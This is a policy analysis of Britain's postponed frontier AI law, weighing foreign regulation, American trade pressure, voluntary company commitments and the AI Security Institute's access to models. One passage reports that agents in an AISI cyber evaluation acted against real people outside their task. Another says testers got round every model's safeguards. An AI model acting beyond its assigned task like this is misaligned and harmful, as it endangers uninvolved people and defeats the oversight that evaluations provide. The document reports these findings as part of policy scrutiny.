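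The usual case for Britain's delay is that a government will know more later. Ziosi presents SB 53 as a way out of a dilemma much like Collingridge's. California passed a light law whose main purpose is to produce the evidence for a heavier one. A government that waits without such a law learns mostly what companies choose to tell it. One drawback, which Ziosi expects, is that California's first decisions about which companies to cover and how to sort incident reports will shape its policy for years. But California can amend the law, and it has a year's experience to go on.

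### Whether Britain already benefits from other countries' laws

If the EU and Californian laws make models safer, British users may benefit even without a British law. In 2012 Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called the spread of EU rules to other countries the "Brussels effect". A company that sells one product worldwide often finds it cheaper to follow the strictest rules everywhere than to make several versions. Frontier models fit that description fairly well. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests about nerve agents to meet an EU requirement to reduce chemical risks, it has no obvious reason to remove those refusals for British customers.

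Britain gets some of the benefits of California's SB 53 even when developers don't change their models. Under the law, developers publish their frameworks and transparency reports online, where AISI's staff can read them. California also protects whistleblowers, and many frontier researchers work there.

The protection Britain gets from these foreign laws has gaps that matter most in an emergency. Developers report incidents to California's emergency services office and to the AI Office in Brussels. Neither law requires them to tell AISI or Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, so British officials depend on a foreign regulator or the company to pass on a warning. In November, the Commission asked where the incidents had affected the EU. If it ordered a dangerous model off the market, the developer could still sell it in Britain, because the order would apply only in the EU.

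British ministers also have no say in whether other governments keep or enforce their laws. The EU has postponed half of its Act once, and the Trump administration is trying to replace state laws with a single national policy.

The argument that foreign laws were already protecting Britain is a better defence of the later postponements than of the first three. In February 2025 no foreign frontier law was in force, although ministers knew the EU's was coming and a British Act would have taken about a year to arrive. By May 2026 California's law had applied for four months, and by that autumn the European Commission could impose fines.

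The foreign laws cover only part of what ministers had planned. They are a reasonable substitute for a British duty to publish safety documents, but not for the narrow bill's central duty, because neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's AI Act gives AISI a right to examine a model. The foreign laws also weaken the objection that a British law would burden developers. A company that already writes a safety framework for California and answers the EU AI Office's questions could send the British government much of the same material with little extra work.

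## Whether American opposition made a British law too expensive

A British law on frontier AI would mostly bind American companies. Even a well-drafted law could therefore be expensive for Britain if President Trump responded with tariffs or the companies invested elsewhere. Observers have often attributed the delay to this risk, but no minister appears to have given that reason in public.

### Paris and the reported decision to wait

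On 11 February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told an AI summit in Paris that too much regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. He complained that some foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies and said America "cannot and will not accept" that, according to CBS News' *Vance warns EU against AI overregulation at summit in Paris*. The Japan Times (2025) reported that his main target was the EU's approach to social media and AI. He did not mention Britain's bill or name a penalty.

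At the same summit Britain and the United States declined to sign a non-binding declaration, backed by 60 countries, that called for an open, inclusive and ethical approach to AI. The British government said it agreed with much of the text but found it unclear on global governance and weak on national security. A minister repeated this explanation almost word for word five months later (Twycross (2025), in *Baroness Twycross to Lord Effingham*). Downing Street told the BBC, "This isn't about the US". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute found it hard to see what the government objected to, while UKAI, a trade body, welcomed the chance to keep working closely with American partners. The official reason, if sincere, was closer to an argument for a British law than against one.

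About two weeks later, the Guardian reported that ministers were holding the bill back to please Washington, but its unnamed sources disagreed with one another. According to Computing, a senior Labour source said there were still "no hard proposals" for the legislation. Another said that a bill had been ready before Christmas, but that ministers feared it would make Britain a less attractive place to develop AI. If the first source was right, Washington had little to object to yet. The second described a worry about investment, which ministers could have had under any American president.

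The technology department replied, in a statement quoted by TechRepublic, that it still intended to legislate, was refining its proposals and would consult the public. A year later, Davé (2026) reported in *AI Report Card Update!* her law firm's suspicion that a "Washington effect" was to blame for the lack of a British law. Although the speech, the refusal to sign and the missing bill are all documented, there is no documentary evidence of a link between them.

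### What Britain stood to lose

Trade was the largest risk. British companies sold roughly £60 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. Trump announced new tariffs on steel and aluminium in the same week as the Paris summit, and later that month the White House issued a memorandum on foreign rules for technology companies. Kirkwood (2026) reports in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* that the White House used the memorandum to threaten tariffs against countries whose taxes or regulations "discriminate" against American firms.

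Critics could call the narrow bill discriminatory, because most of the companies it covered were American. That charge would have been harder to make against a broad law that also covered every British bank and hospital.

The risk of American retaliation may have given a minister reason to hesitate, depending on how likely it was. Suppose Washington had responded by adding ten percentage points to its tariff on all British goods for a year. On £60 billion of exports, the extra duty would come to £6 billion. This is only a rough guide to the damage, because American importers would pay some of the duty and some of the trade would stop. The expected duty would be £300 million if the chance of retaliation was 5 per cent, and £1.2 billion if it was 20 per cent. The larger figure is a lot to risk for a bill that might do almost as much good six months later.

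Britain's experience with its digital services tax suggests that American opposition was unlikely to make a frontier AI law too expensive. The tax takes 2 per cent of the revenue that large search engines, social media services and online marketplaces earn from British users. It raised more than £800 million in 2024–25, according to LBC's *Trump threatens UK and other countries with 100% tariffs over digital taxes*. American governments have complained about it since 2020. Yet in May 2025 Britain and the United States agreed an Economic Prosperity Deal that cut the American tariff on British cars and, according to Global Trade Alert, left the tax unchanged.

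Kirkwood writes that Starmer's government nearly gave up the tax, and a new law might have caused more offence than an old tax. Still, if Trump would sign a trade deal with Britain while it took hundreds of millions of pounds a year from American technology companies, he would probably also have signed one if Britain had asked a few of them to let AISI test their models.

### What became of the technology deal

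In September 2025, during Trump's state visit, the British and American governments signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, a memorandum covering AI, quantum computing and nuclear energy. Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and CoreWeave announced £31 billion of investment alongside it, mostly in AI infrastructure. The investment was Britain's most visible reward for staying close to Washington, though some of the companies might have built in Britain anyway.

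In the deal, the two governments did promise to work on "advancing pro-innovation AI policy frameworks", and lawyers quoted in Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* thought this could shape British law for years. But the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) also lists a stronger partnership between AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, partly to improve their understanding of the most advanced models. The Trump administration was therefore content for AISI to study these models. The narrow bill would have gone further in the same direction by making that study compulsory for the companies.

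In December 2025 the United States suspended the Tech Prosperity Deal, and Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science policy, said it could resume only once Britain made "substantial progress" in trade talks. TRT World's *UK seeks swift talks after US pauses tech cooperation deal* mentions American frustration over British rules on food and industrial goods. ITPro's *UK's 'Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground* adds the digital services tax and the Online Safety Act, and explains that the technology deal had always depended on progress with the May 2025 trade deal.

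By February 2026 officials had tentatively restarted work on the nuclear energy part of the US-UK tech deal, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify (CNA's *US-UK tech deal cautiously restarts with focus on nuclear projects, FT reports*). The AI and quantum parts were stalled, according to *СМИ* (2026), a summary of the same report by the Russian state news agency РИА Новости. In October Kirkwood still described the revival as partial and noted that companies had abandoned some of their pledges.

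Britain had no frontier AI law and no bill before Parliament during these months, but this restraint did not save the deal. A law might have made matters worse, but the two governments had already quarrelled over food, tax and online content, and a testing duty for a few companies would have added little to those disputes.

Waiting for a trade deal is also risky, because the deal may restrict the later law. *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2025) warns that clauses protecting source code, the instructions that programmers write, can stop governments from demanding access to it, which makes AI systems harder to audit. Project DisCo, a blog run by an American technology trade association, calls for such a clause in a deal with Britain and cites the first Trump administration's agreement with Canada and Mexico as the standard. That agreement lets regulators demand source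 code for a specific investigation, but a routine requirement to hand it over would be harder to defend. AISI can do much of its testing without source code, but officials who postponed the bill for the sake of trade would still have needed to make sure that trade negotiators did not agree to terms that ruled out part of it.

### What Washington threatened to punish

| Date | American action | Complaint |
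|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Vance's speech in Paris | European rules on social media and AI |
| February 2025 | Memorandum threatening tariffs | Taxes and regulations that discriminate against American firms |
| December 2025 | Suspension of the technology deal | Slow trade talks, with food rules, the digital tax and online safety reportedly behind them |
| June 2026 | Threat of 100 per cent tariffs | Digital services taxes |

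Vance's speech was the only one of these that dealt directly with AI regulation, and it contained no specific threat. The February memorandum was broad enough to cover a frontier AI law, but there is no public record of the United States using it, or any other threat, against a British law on AI safety. American officials may have said more in private, but even the Labour sources who blamed Washington for the delay did not report it.

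In June 2026 Trump made a much more explicit threat, writing that any country imposing a digital services tax would face a 100 per cent tariff on all its goods, whatever trade deals it had signed. In August his trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that this was not a bluff, and Britain signalled that it might reconsider the tax (Ventura 2026, *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services Tax After Trump Tariff Threat*). Greer set no deadline, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad (*الممثل التجاري الأمريكي : ترامب لا يمزح بشأن فرض رسوم 100% على بريطانيا*). Kirkwood thinks online safety rules may be even more contentious than the tax. Ministers therefore had good reason to be cautious about both, but by the summer of 2026 they also knew quite precisely what Trump objected to, and this did not include a duty to share models with AISI.

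### Places that legislated anyway

The EU had the strictest AI law of any American trading partner when it agreed a 15 per cent tariff on most of its goods in the summer of 2025. Japan, whose new AI law contained no penalties, agreed the same rate. So did South Korea, which had passed a law in December 2024 with safety duties for the most heavily trained models. Three trading partners are a small sample, but their tariff rates did not rise with the strictness of their AI laws. Britain got a lower rate, 10 per cent, mainly because the United States does not run a large trade deficit with it.

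Countries with AI laws still got technology deals with the United States. It signed one with South Korea in October 2025 and another with Sweden in May 2026, both under the same name as the British deal (White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between The Government of the United States of America* (2026)). Sweden is in the EU, so the AI Act applies there in full. South Korea is the more useful comparison for Britain because it negotiates alone and has a smaller economy. It softened its law by promising not to fine anybody for at least the first year, and a British government worried about American opposition could have done the same.

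The Trump administration has retaliated against Europe over other rules. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner, and four campaigners against online hate and disinformation from entering the United States, accusing them of censorship. It has also threatened action over European fines and digital regulations. None of these measures was a response to the AI Act's duties on frontier models. But the EU has yet to fine anyone for breaching those duties, so we don't know how the United States would react to a large fine.

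The administration attacked AI laws much more directly at home. In December 2025 Trump ordered the justice department to challenge state AI laws in court, though New York went ahead with its RAISE Act. The order shows hostility to AI regulation, but the main reason it gave was that 50 states might pass 50 different laws, which doesn't apply to a British law.

Concessions have not reliably brought relief either. Global Trade Alert reports that Canada dropped its digital tax in June 2025 to keep trade talks going. About a month later, Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods to 35 per cent.

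### Whether the wait had an end

In February 2025, waiting until the summer made some sense, because Trump had taken office a few weeks earlier and had ordered his officials to write an AI action plan within 180 days. The plan, published on 23 July, was hostile to regulation in general but called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate frontier models for national security risks. A British minister who read it could reasonably have concluded that a short bill on testing was safe to introduce, but by then the government had already dropped the narrow bill in favour of a larger one. No minister ever said which American decision Britain was waiting for, so nobody could tell when the wait was over.

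American policy was no easier to align with in late 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) reports that by July the executive had moved back towards evaluating models before release. In September Trump called worldwide regulation a "globalist scheme" after Andy Burnham proposed a single set of global principles (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*). Days later Trump signed an accord with leading AI companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

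Some members of Congress want binding rules. On 23 July 2026, three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives. It would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations and let officials adjust that threshold by rule. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and report incidents, and the very largest would also have to hire licensed outside auditors. If a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the commerce secretary could suspend its development, release or internal use, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These rules go well beyond what Kyle proposed for Britain.

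Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms, and in one exit poll 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Legislators from both parties are preparing bills, a few of which would ban superintelligence outright. But Crowell & Moring expect divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Trump, who can veto any bill, is in office until January 2029. A British government that waited for a settled American position could easily wait another two years. If it aligned itself with Congress instead of the president, it would already be legislating.

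### Early 2025 and late 2026

In early 2025 the diplomatic case for delay was reasonable. The new administration was unpredictable and had just threatened tariffs over foreign technology rules, and Britain was about to negotiate a trade deal. Nobody knew which rules Trump would fight over. A few months' delay would do little harm by comparison, provided that officials kept working on the bill. Publishing a draft would also have let the government see how Washington reacted before Parliament was committed to anything.

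By late 2026, American opposition was a much weaker reason to postpone the law. Ministers had watched the technology deal stall over unrelated disputes, and had seen Sweden and South Korea sign similar deals despite their AI laws. They had also become more willing to annoy Washington over other issues. In June Kyle, by then business secretary, suggested a technology partnership with the EU modelled on the American one (Martuscelli, *UK business secretary moots tech deal with EU*, 2026). By September Trump's trade envoy was accusing London of choosing "Brussels over America" (Euronews, *Trump trade envoy claims London is choosing 'Brussels over America'*, 2026).

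Burnham still agreed to follow EU rules on food and drink at a summit in Brussels on 20 November, although British food rules were already one of the American complaints. He also agreed to launch a digital partnership covering AI and online safety (The News International's *EU–UK Summit*). The government judged the food deal worth the friction because it might add up to £5.1 billion a year to the economy by 2040. A government willing to take that risk for food trade could probably take a smaller one for AI testing.

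Washington's control over AISI's access to American models is a better reason for caution. In September the White House asked companies to withhold new models until American officials had reviewed them, and it had reportedly reversed the request by 11 October (Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). An administration angry about a British law could block access again, which would hurt AISI more directly than a tariff. But the White House first blocked access when Britain had no such law, so delaying the law offered little protection.

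## Whether voluntary commitments held and whether legal powers would have done better

AISI's access to models rests mostly on promises developers made at two summits in 2023 and 2024. Developers have kept some and stretched or dropped others. A British law could have dealt with some of the failures, but probably not the most serious one, when the White House asked American companies in September 2026 to withhold models from AISI.

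### What the companies promised

At Bletchley Park on 2 November 2023, governments and leading developers backed a plan to work together on testing new models before and after release. The British government published the plan as a statement by the summit's chair. Greg Clark, then chair of the Commons science committee, described it as an agreement that developers would submit new models to the institute, according to Tech Monitor. The statement was looser than that, because it did not specify how early a developer had to share a model or how much access testers should get, and it set no penalty for refusing.

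The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more detailed. Sixteen companies signed them, and four more joined later. Each promised to assess severe risks before releasing a model, to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

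Under the Seoul commitments, each company chose its own risk thresholds and could change them later. The companies' only commitment on government testing was to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing risks, if at all. A company could therefore honour the commitments without giving AISI a model to test.

### Frameworks, a late report and a dropped pledge

By March 2025, METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, had counted 12 companies with published frameworks. All 12 had signed at Seoul, so eight of the 20 signatories had missed the deadline. The count included Elon Musk's xAI, which had published only a draft. It promised a final version within three months but took about six months to publish it.

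Most of the companies that published nothing, such as IBM and Samsung, were not building frontier models, so the narrow bill would not have covered them. The French developer Mistral published no framework in time for Paris, but it later signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires developers of the most advanced models to write a similar document. A legal duty seems to have given Mistral a reason to commit itself that the Seoul promise had not.

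The best-known dispute over compliance concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available on 25 March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its first safety document, a short model card, 22 days later. A fuller report followed at the end of April. In an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI in August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google told Time magazine that it was fulfilling them and that its models went through rigorous safety checks, including by AISI.

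The Seoul commitments include public transparency but set no deadline for a report on each model, so Google could claim to have complied. Google's critics could reply that a safety report is of little use to people who have already been using the model for three weeks. A statute could have settled the question with a requirement to publish by the day of release, as California's now does for the largest developers. But ministers described the narrow bill as concerned with giving information to the government, so it might not have required Google to publish anything.

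Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 was more serious. The company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the model it was building. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

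Both changes have a reasonable argument behind them. A developer that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals, and the public may be no safer if the rivals carry on. A law binding every leading developer would reduce that problem, but the narrow bill would have done little about it, because ministers planned to let companies set their own thresholds. California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge, but it does not prevent such a retreat. It allows a company to change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

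*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises that American developers and others had made to the Biden administration in 2023. The scores followed a detailed guide and were based on what each company had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and the average was just over 50 per cent. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

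These scores measure disclosure, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would have scored badly. They also concern promises made in Washington, although those overlap with the British ones. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders cannot check whether companies keep their promises than that companies usually break them. A safety promise that cannot be checked is nearly as bad as a broken one, because nobody can rely on it.

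*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached 52 per cent. Hardly any of the frameworks quantified the risk the company would tolerate or specified which capabilities would make it pause development. Even full compliance would therefore have left large gaps, and a bill that only made the frameworks enforceable would not have closed them.

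In October 2026, some 400 scientists from 34 countries wrote in an open letter that the industry's voluntary commitments were not enough. The Hungarian report *Tudósok százai így tennének pórázt az AI-ra* (Infostart, 2026) says the signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wanted a body to set containment standards and register serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He thought the recent incidents were mainly engineering mistakes, but safety rules can reduce those too.

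### What AISI has tested and changed

Access to models before release was poor at first. In 2024 the Commons science committee complained that some developers were not sharing them in advance, a complaint based on reports by Politico, according to Computer Weekly. The committee wanted the next government to name any developer that held back a model. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election* notes that the committee feared an institute without the power to compel developers might continue to have trouble getting access.

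AISI's access to models improved without new legal powers. Anthropic gave AISI its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model before releasing it in June 2024, and by the end of that year AISI and its American counterpart had jointly tested an updated version and OpenAI's o1 before release. Peter Kyle had some evidence when he said in November 2024 that the voluntary agreements were working. This helps to justify the first two postponements, since ministers could see that access was improving.

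By October 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models, according to an answer by Kanishka Narayan in Parallel Parliament. He gave the same figure in April 2026, so it is hard to tell how quickly the work was growing. The figure also combines tests done before and after release. Testing after release can still help a developer repair its safeguards, but by then the public has already been exposed to the model.

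The evidence about what changed as a result is better. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI's testers, in their work on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse. Some of the reports led to engineering fixes, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules. To help the testers, OpenAI had let them use versions of its models with protections removed and see the reasoning of its safety monitor, neither of which ordinary customers can do.

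AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that its testers found ways round the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time an expert needed to get round the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Narayan said at the time that AISI worked with developers to find and fix vulnerabilities before wide use, according to Computer Weekly. AISI was not solely responsible for the improvement, since the companies also have their own safety teams and other outside testers.

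In 2026 AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. On 1 December it reported that this model and a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into a simulated company network that had taken five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra needed just over five hours without human help, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The network had no human defenders and the usual safeguards were off, so the result does not show that a customer could attack a real company as easily. Still, AISI thought it had probably underestimated what the models could do.

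Ministers use AISI's work. In his 7 September statement to Parliament, *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) cited its estimate of how quickly models were improving at cyber tasks. Without its own testers, the government would have had to take such a figure from the companies.

AISI also has limits that a law giving it access to models would not remove. In August 2026 it reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people outside their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened internet controls, introduced live monitoring and redesigned its evaluations, and it resumed most of its work only at the end of September (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). For several weeks, AISI could not have run its riskiest cyber tests even if a court had ordered a company to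 hand over a model.

AISI also cannot stop a release. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told the Commons business committee on 13 October that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

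At the same hearing, the companies made a new promise. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said his company would urgently investigate a warning from AISI or the security services, and could halt a model's training or release. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if one of those bodies produced convincing evidence of danger (TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*). Anthropic would still decide what counted as convincing. Both men also said their companies do not fully control models that other firms host, which suggests that a law would need to cover hosting companies as well as developers.

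Duff Gordon pointed to GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI had scrapped. He said the model had not refused enough requests or progressed enough on alignment, according to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*. This is good evidence that a company will sometimes give up a launch voluntarily, but weaker evidence that it will do so when its own staff are satisfied and AISI's are not, which is when a legal power would be most useful.

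### The loss of access in autumn 2026

AISI had received Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before release, a minister told the Lords, according to Westminster Brief. The first warning came in June 2026, when the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive banning anyone without American nationality from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Dutch IT Channel's *VS blokkeert toegang tot Claude-modellen Fable 5 en Mythos 5*. *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026) reported that security specialists quickly asked for the temporary ban to be lifted. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) treated the ban as more evidence that the United States needed stable regulation.

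On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its testing before a release. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

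De Zoete confirmed the loss in a letter to Liam Byrne, the business committee's chair, but played it down. He wrote that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model, and that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. He argued that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models from across the industry that marked jumps in capability, Mint reports. That was a fair point about AISI's overall access, but Mythos 5.1 was a restricted model with relaxed safeguards, the sort of system AISI would particularly have wanted to examine.

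On 22 September Anthropic and OpenAI launched three more models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's cyber office had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. A senior American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier, so if that is right, American officials had either applied the policy loosely or cleared that model very quickly. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard.

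Narayan announced on 12 October that AISI was again testing the latest models. He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon but not the others, according to The Indian Express, so it is unclear whether AISI ever received Mythos 5.1. The Telegraph attributed the change to Narayan's lobbying (LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*), while he credited a recent summit with King Charles where ministers and technology executives had talked. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but that he was very confident AISI could test the current generation (NDTV Profit).

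The interruption lasted about six weeks from the launch of Mythos 5.1. The cause of the first refusal is still uncertain. Mint and LBC both link it to the White House request, but the request became public more than three weeks after the launch, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had given AISI no explanation. If Anthropic itself decided not to share the model, a British legal duty to share it might have changed that decision. But if Washington told Anthropic not to share it, the duty would have put the company under conflicting demands.

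### Whether a statute would have prevented it

The most obvious British duty would require a developer to submit a model to AISI before selling it in Britain. That duty would not have applied to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations. Parliament could have written a wider duty covering any advanced model built by a company that does business in Britain, but this would have been much harder to enforce, because Britain would have been demanding a model that was not on sale there from a company based abroad. The models launched on 22 September would have been a better test of the simpler duty, assuming the companies wanted to sell them in Britain.

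Suppose an American developer earns $50 billion a year, $2 billion of it in Britain. That 4 per cent share is probably roughly realistic, since Britain produces about 3 per cent of the world's output. The developer has a new model ready, and British law requires it to submit the model to AISI before selling it in Britain. The White House asks the developer to refuse for six weeks.

If it keeps the new model out of Britain during that time, most British customers will go on using the old one. Say it loses a tenth of its British revenue:

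$2 billion × 6/52 × 0.1 ≈ $23 million

These numbers are invented for illustration. The developer has three choices:

| Choice | Does AISI get the model? | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the model and defy Washington | Yes | Lost goodwill if Washington has only asked, or possible prosecution if it has issued a binding order |
| Withhold the model from Britain | No | About $23 million |
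| Sell it in Britain without submitting it | No | $1 million with a fine like California's, or $1.5 billion with one like the EU's |

If the fine is $1 million, the developer loses least by selling the model in Britain untested. Raising the fine to $1.5 billion makes it cheaper to stay out of the British market for six weeks. The developer would give AISI the model only if defying Washington would hurt it less than either option. That is very unlikely when the American demand is binding, because deliberate breaches of American export controls can carry up to 20 years in prison. A tougher British penalty would therefore change whether British customers got the model, but probably not whether AISI did.

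There is some precedent for withholding the model. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for cloud storage from new British customers, after the Home Office had reportedly ordered it to provide a way into encrypted data. American officials objected to the order, and that August the American director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop it. Most AI safety campaigners would judge this dispute differently because it was about privacy, but it shows how an American company and its government may respond when Britain demands access to a product.

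Keeping a model out of Britain does not protect the country from its effects. A criminal abroad could still use the model against a British hospital, while the hospital's security staff could not use it to look for weaknesses in their systems. Lord Booth-Smith told MPs that Mythos was finding tens of thousands of vulnerabilities a month, so a country without it loses some ability to defend itself.

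A statute might still have helped. Companies could legally refuse the White House's September request, so a developer that wanted to keep working with AISI could have told American officials that British law required it to do so in order to sell in Britain. The White House could have responded with a binding order, as it did in June, but that would have taken more effort and drawn more attention.

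A British law would also give the developer a financial reason to lobby American officials to clear its models for AISI quickly. Delaying one new model by six weeks would cost the developer little, but a ban that lasted for years could eventually cost it most of the $2 billion as its old models became obsolete. Britain's market is large enough to justify some lobbying, though probably not large enough to make a company break American law.

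Britain has more influence over Google DeepMind than over any other AI company, because DeepMind's headquarters and many of its researchers are in London. The Indian Express describes Britain as having no major AI developer of its own, which is right in terms of ownership, since DeepMind belongs to the American company Alphabet. But a British court can order people in London to produce documents much more easily than people in San Francisco. An American ban like the one in June would also hurt Google badly, because it could stop DeepMind's British staff from working on their own models.

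That influence has limits. Google could keep the finished model on American servers or move sensitive work to California. Ministers could respond with the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which lets them forbid people doing business in Britain to comply with certain foreign orders that damage British trading interests. If they used it, DeepMind would have to break one country's law or the other's. Britain's legal powers would also have been strongest over DeepMind, which was still cooperating in September. The reports of the White House request named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

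Better drafting could avoid much of the conflict. Parliament could let a developer delay submission while a foreign government reviewed the model, or accept the results of an approved foreign tester. Australia is considering something similar. According to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the Australian government announced in November 2026 that frontier companies would have to allow independent evaluation, and a parliamentary committee suggested that those training models abroad could comply through the international network of AI safety institutes. If British law accepted foreign results, an American test of Mythos 5.1 could have satisfied it. But Britain would then depend on the United States to test properly and to share what it found.

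### Trust and compulsion

The concern that compulsion would make companies more guarded is strongest for information and help that a law cannot easily describe. A statute can require a developer to hand over a model by a certain date, but it is much harder to write a duty for its engineers to tell AISI where they think the safeguards are weakest, or to spend a weekend helping testers set up an attack. OpenAI gave AISI its monitor's reasoning and unprotected versions of its models without any law requiring it. If a law had listed exactly what to provide, OpenAI's lawyers might have advised it to provide nothing more.

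De Zoete's refusal to certify models fits this argument. A company that needed AISI's approval would have a commercial reason to dispute every bad result. At present, a company that gets a bad result faces only the work of fixing the problem and perhaps some embarrassment.

The usual reply is to give the powers to a separate regulator, as the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed, although companies may still worry that AISI's findings will reach the regulator. Air safety offers a way to reduce that worry. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can compel people to give evidence, but it investigates to prevent accidents and does not apportion blame. The law restricts the release of witness statements, and a different body, the Civil Aviation Authority, enforces the rules.

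The Australian committee wants a similar protection for AI. Companies would have to report certain incidents. Regulators could not use those reports to impose penalties, but they could still investigate independently and punish what they found. The committee also wants evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. A British law could have applied the same protection to whatever developers told AISI.

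The comparison with aviation is imperfect. An airline usually talks to investigators after a crash, when everybody knows something went wrong. AISI needs information about an unreleased product that competitors would pay a great deal to see. A promise of immunity from fines would not remove developers' fear of a leak, but they already take that risk when they share models voluntarily.

ControlAI would prefer AISI itself to be the regulator, with power to enforce safety standards. A single body would avoid duplicated work and arguments over who should act. But it would also worsen the trust problem, because the official who asked a company about a weakness could then fine the company for it. A separate regulator is better for a government that mainly wants to learn about models.

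Legal powers could make some companies less open with the AI Security Institute (AISI), but the risk is probably limited. Anthropic told MPs in October that rules should be mandatory, and OpenAI said that some should be, starting with incident reporting. Neither is likely to stop working with AISI because Parliament passed rules it had asked for. Google DeepMind's representative would not endorse a binding framework and wanted to concentrate on standards, while Meta's representative praised Britain's existing sector regulators. These two companies are the most likely to become less open. But DeepMind has recently expanded its research partnership with AISI, and it has as much reason as its rivals to want its safeguards tested.

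Relying on trust has a drawback too, because the public can see very little of what happens. Byrne complained in September that his committee had asked in July to meet AISI and had waited almost two months for a reply, only to be offered a date when MPs would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* had argued in 2024 that AISI's approach was failing to provide proper assurance that systems were safe, and called for statutory powers to replace the voluntary arrangement. Putting AISI on a statutory footing could at least have obliged it to report to Parliament on which developers had shared which models and when, without affecting its relations with their engineers.

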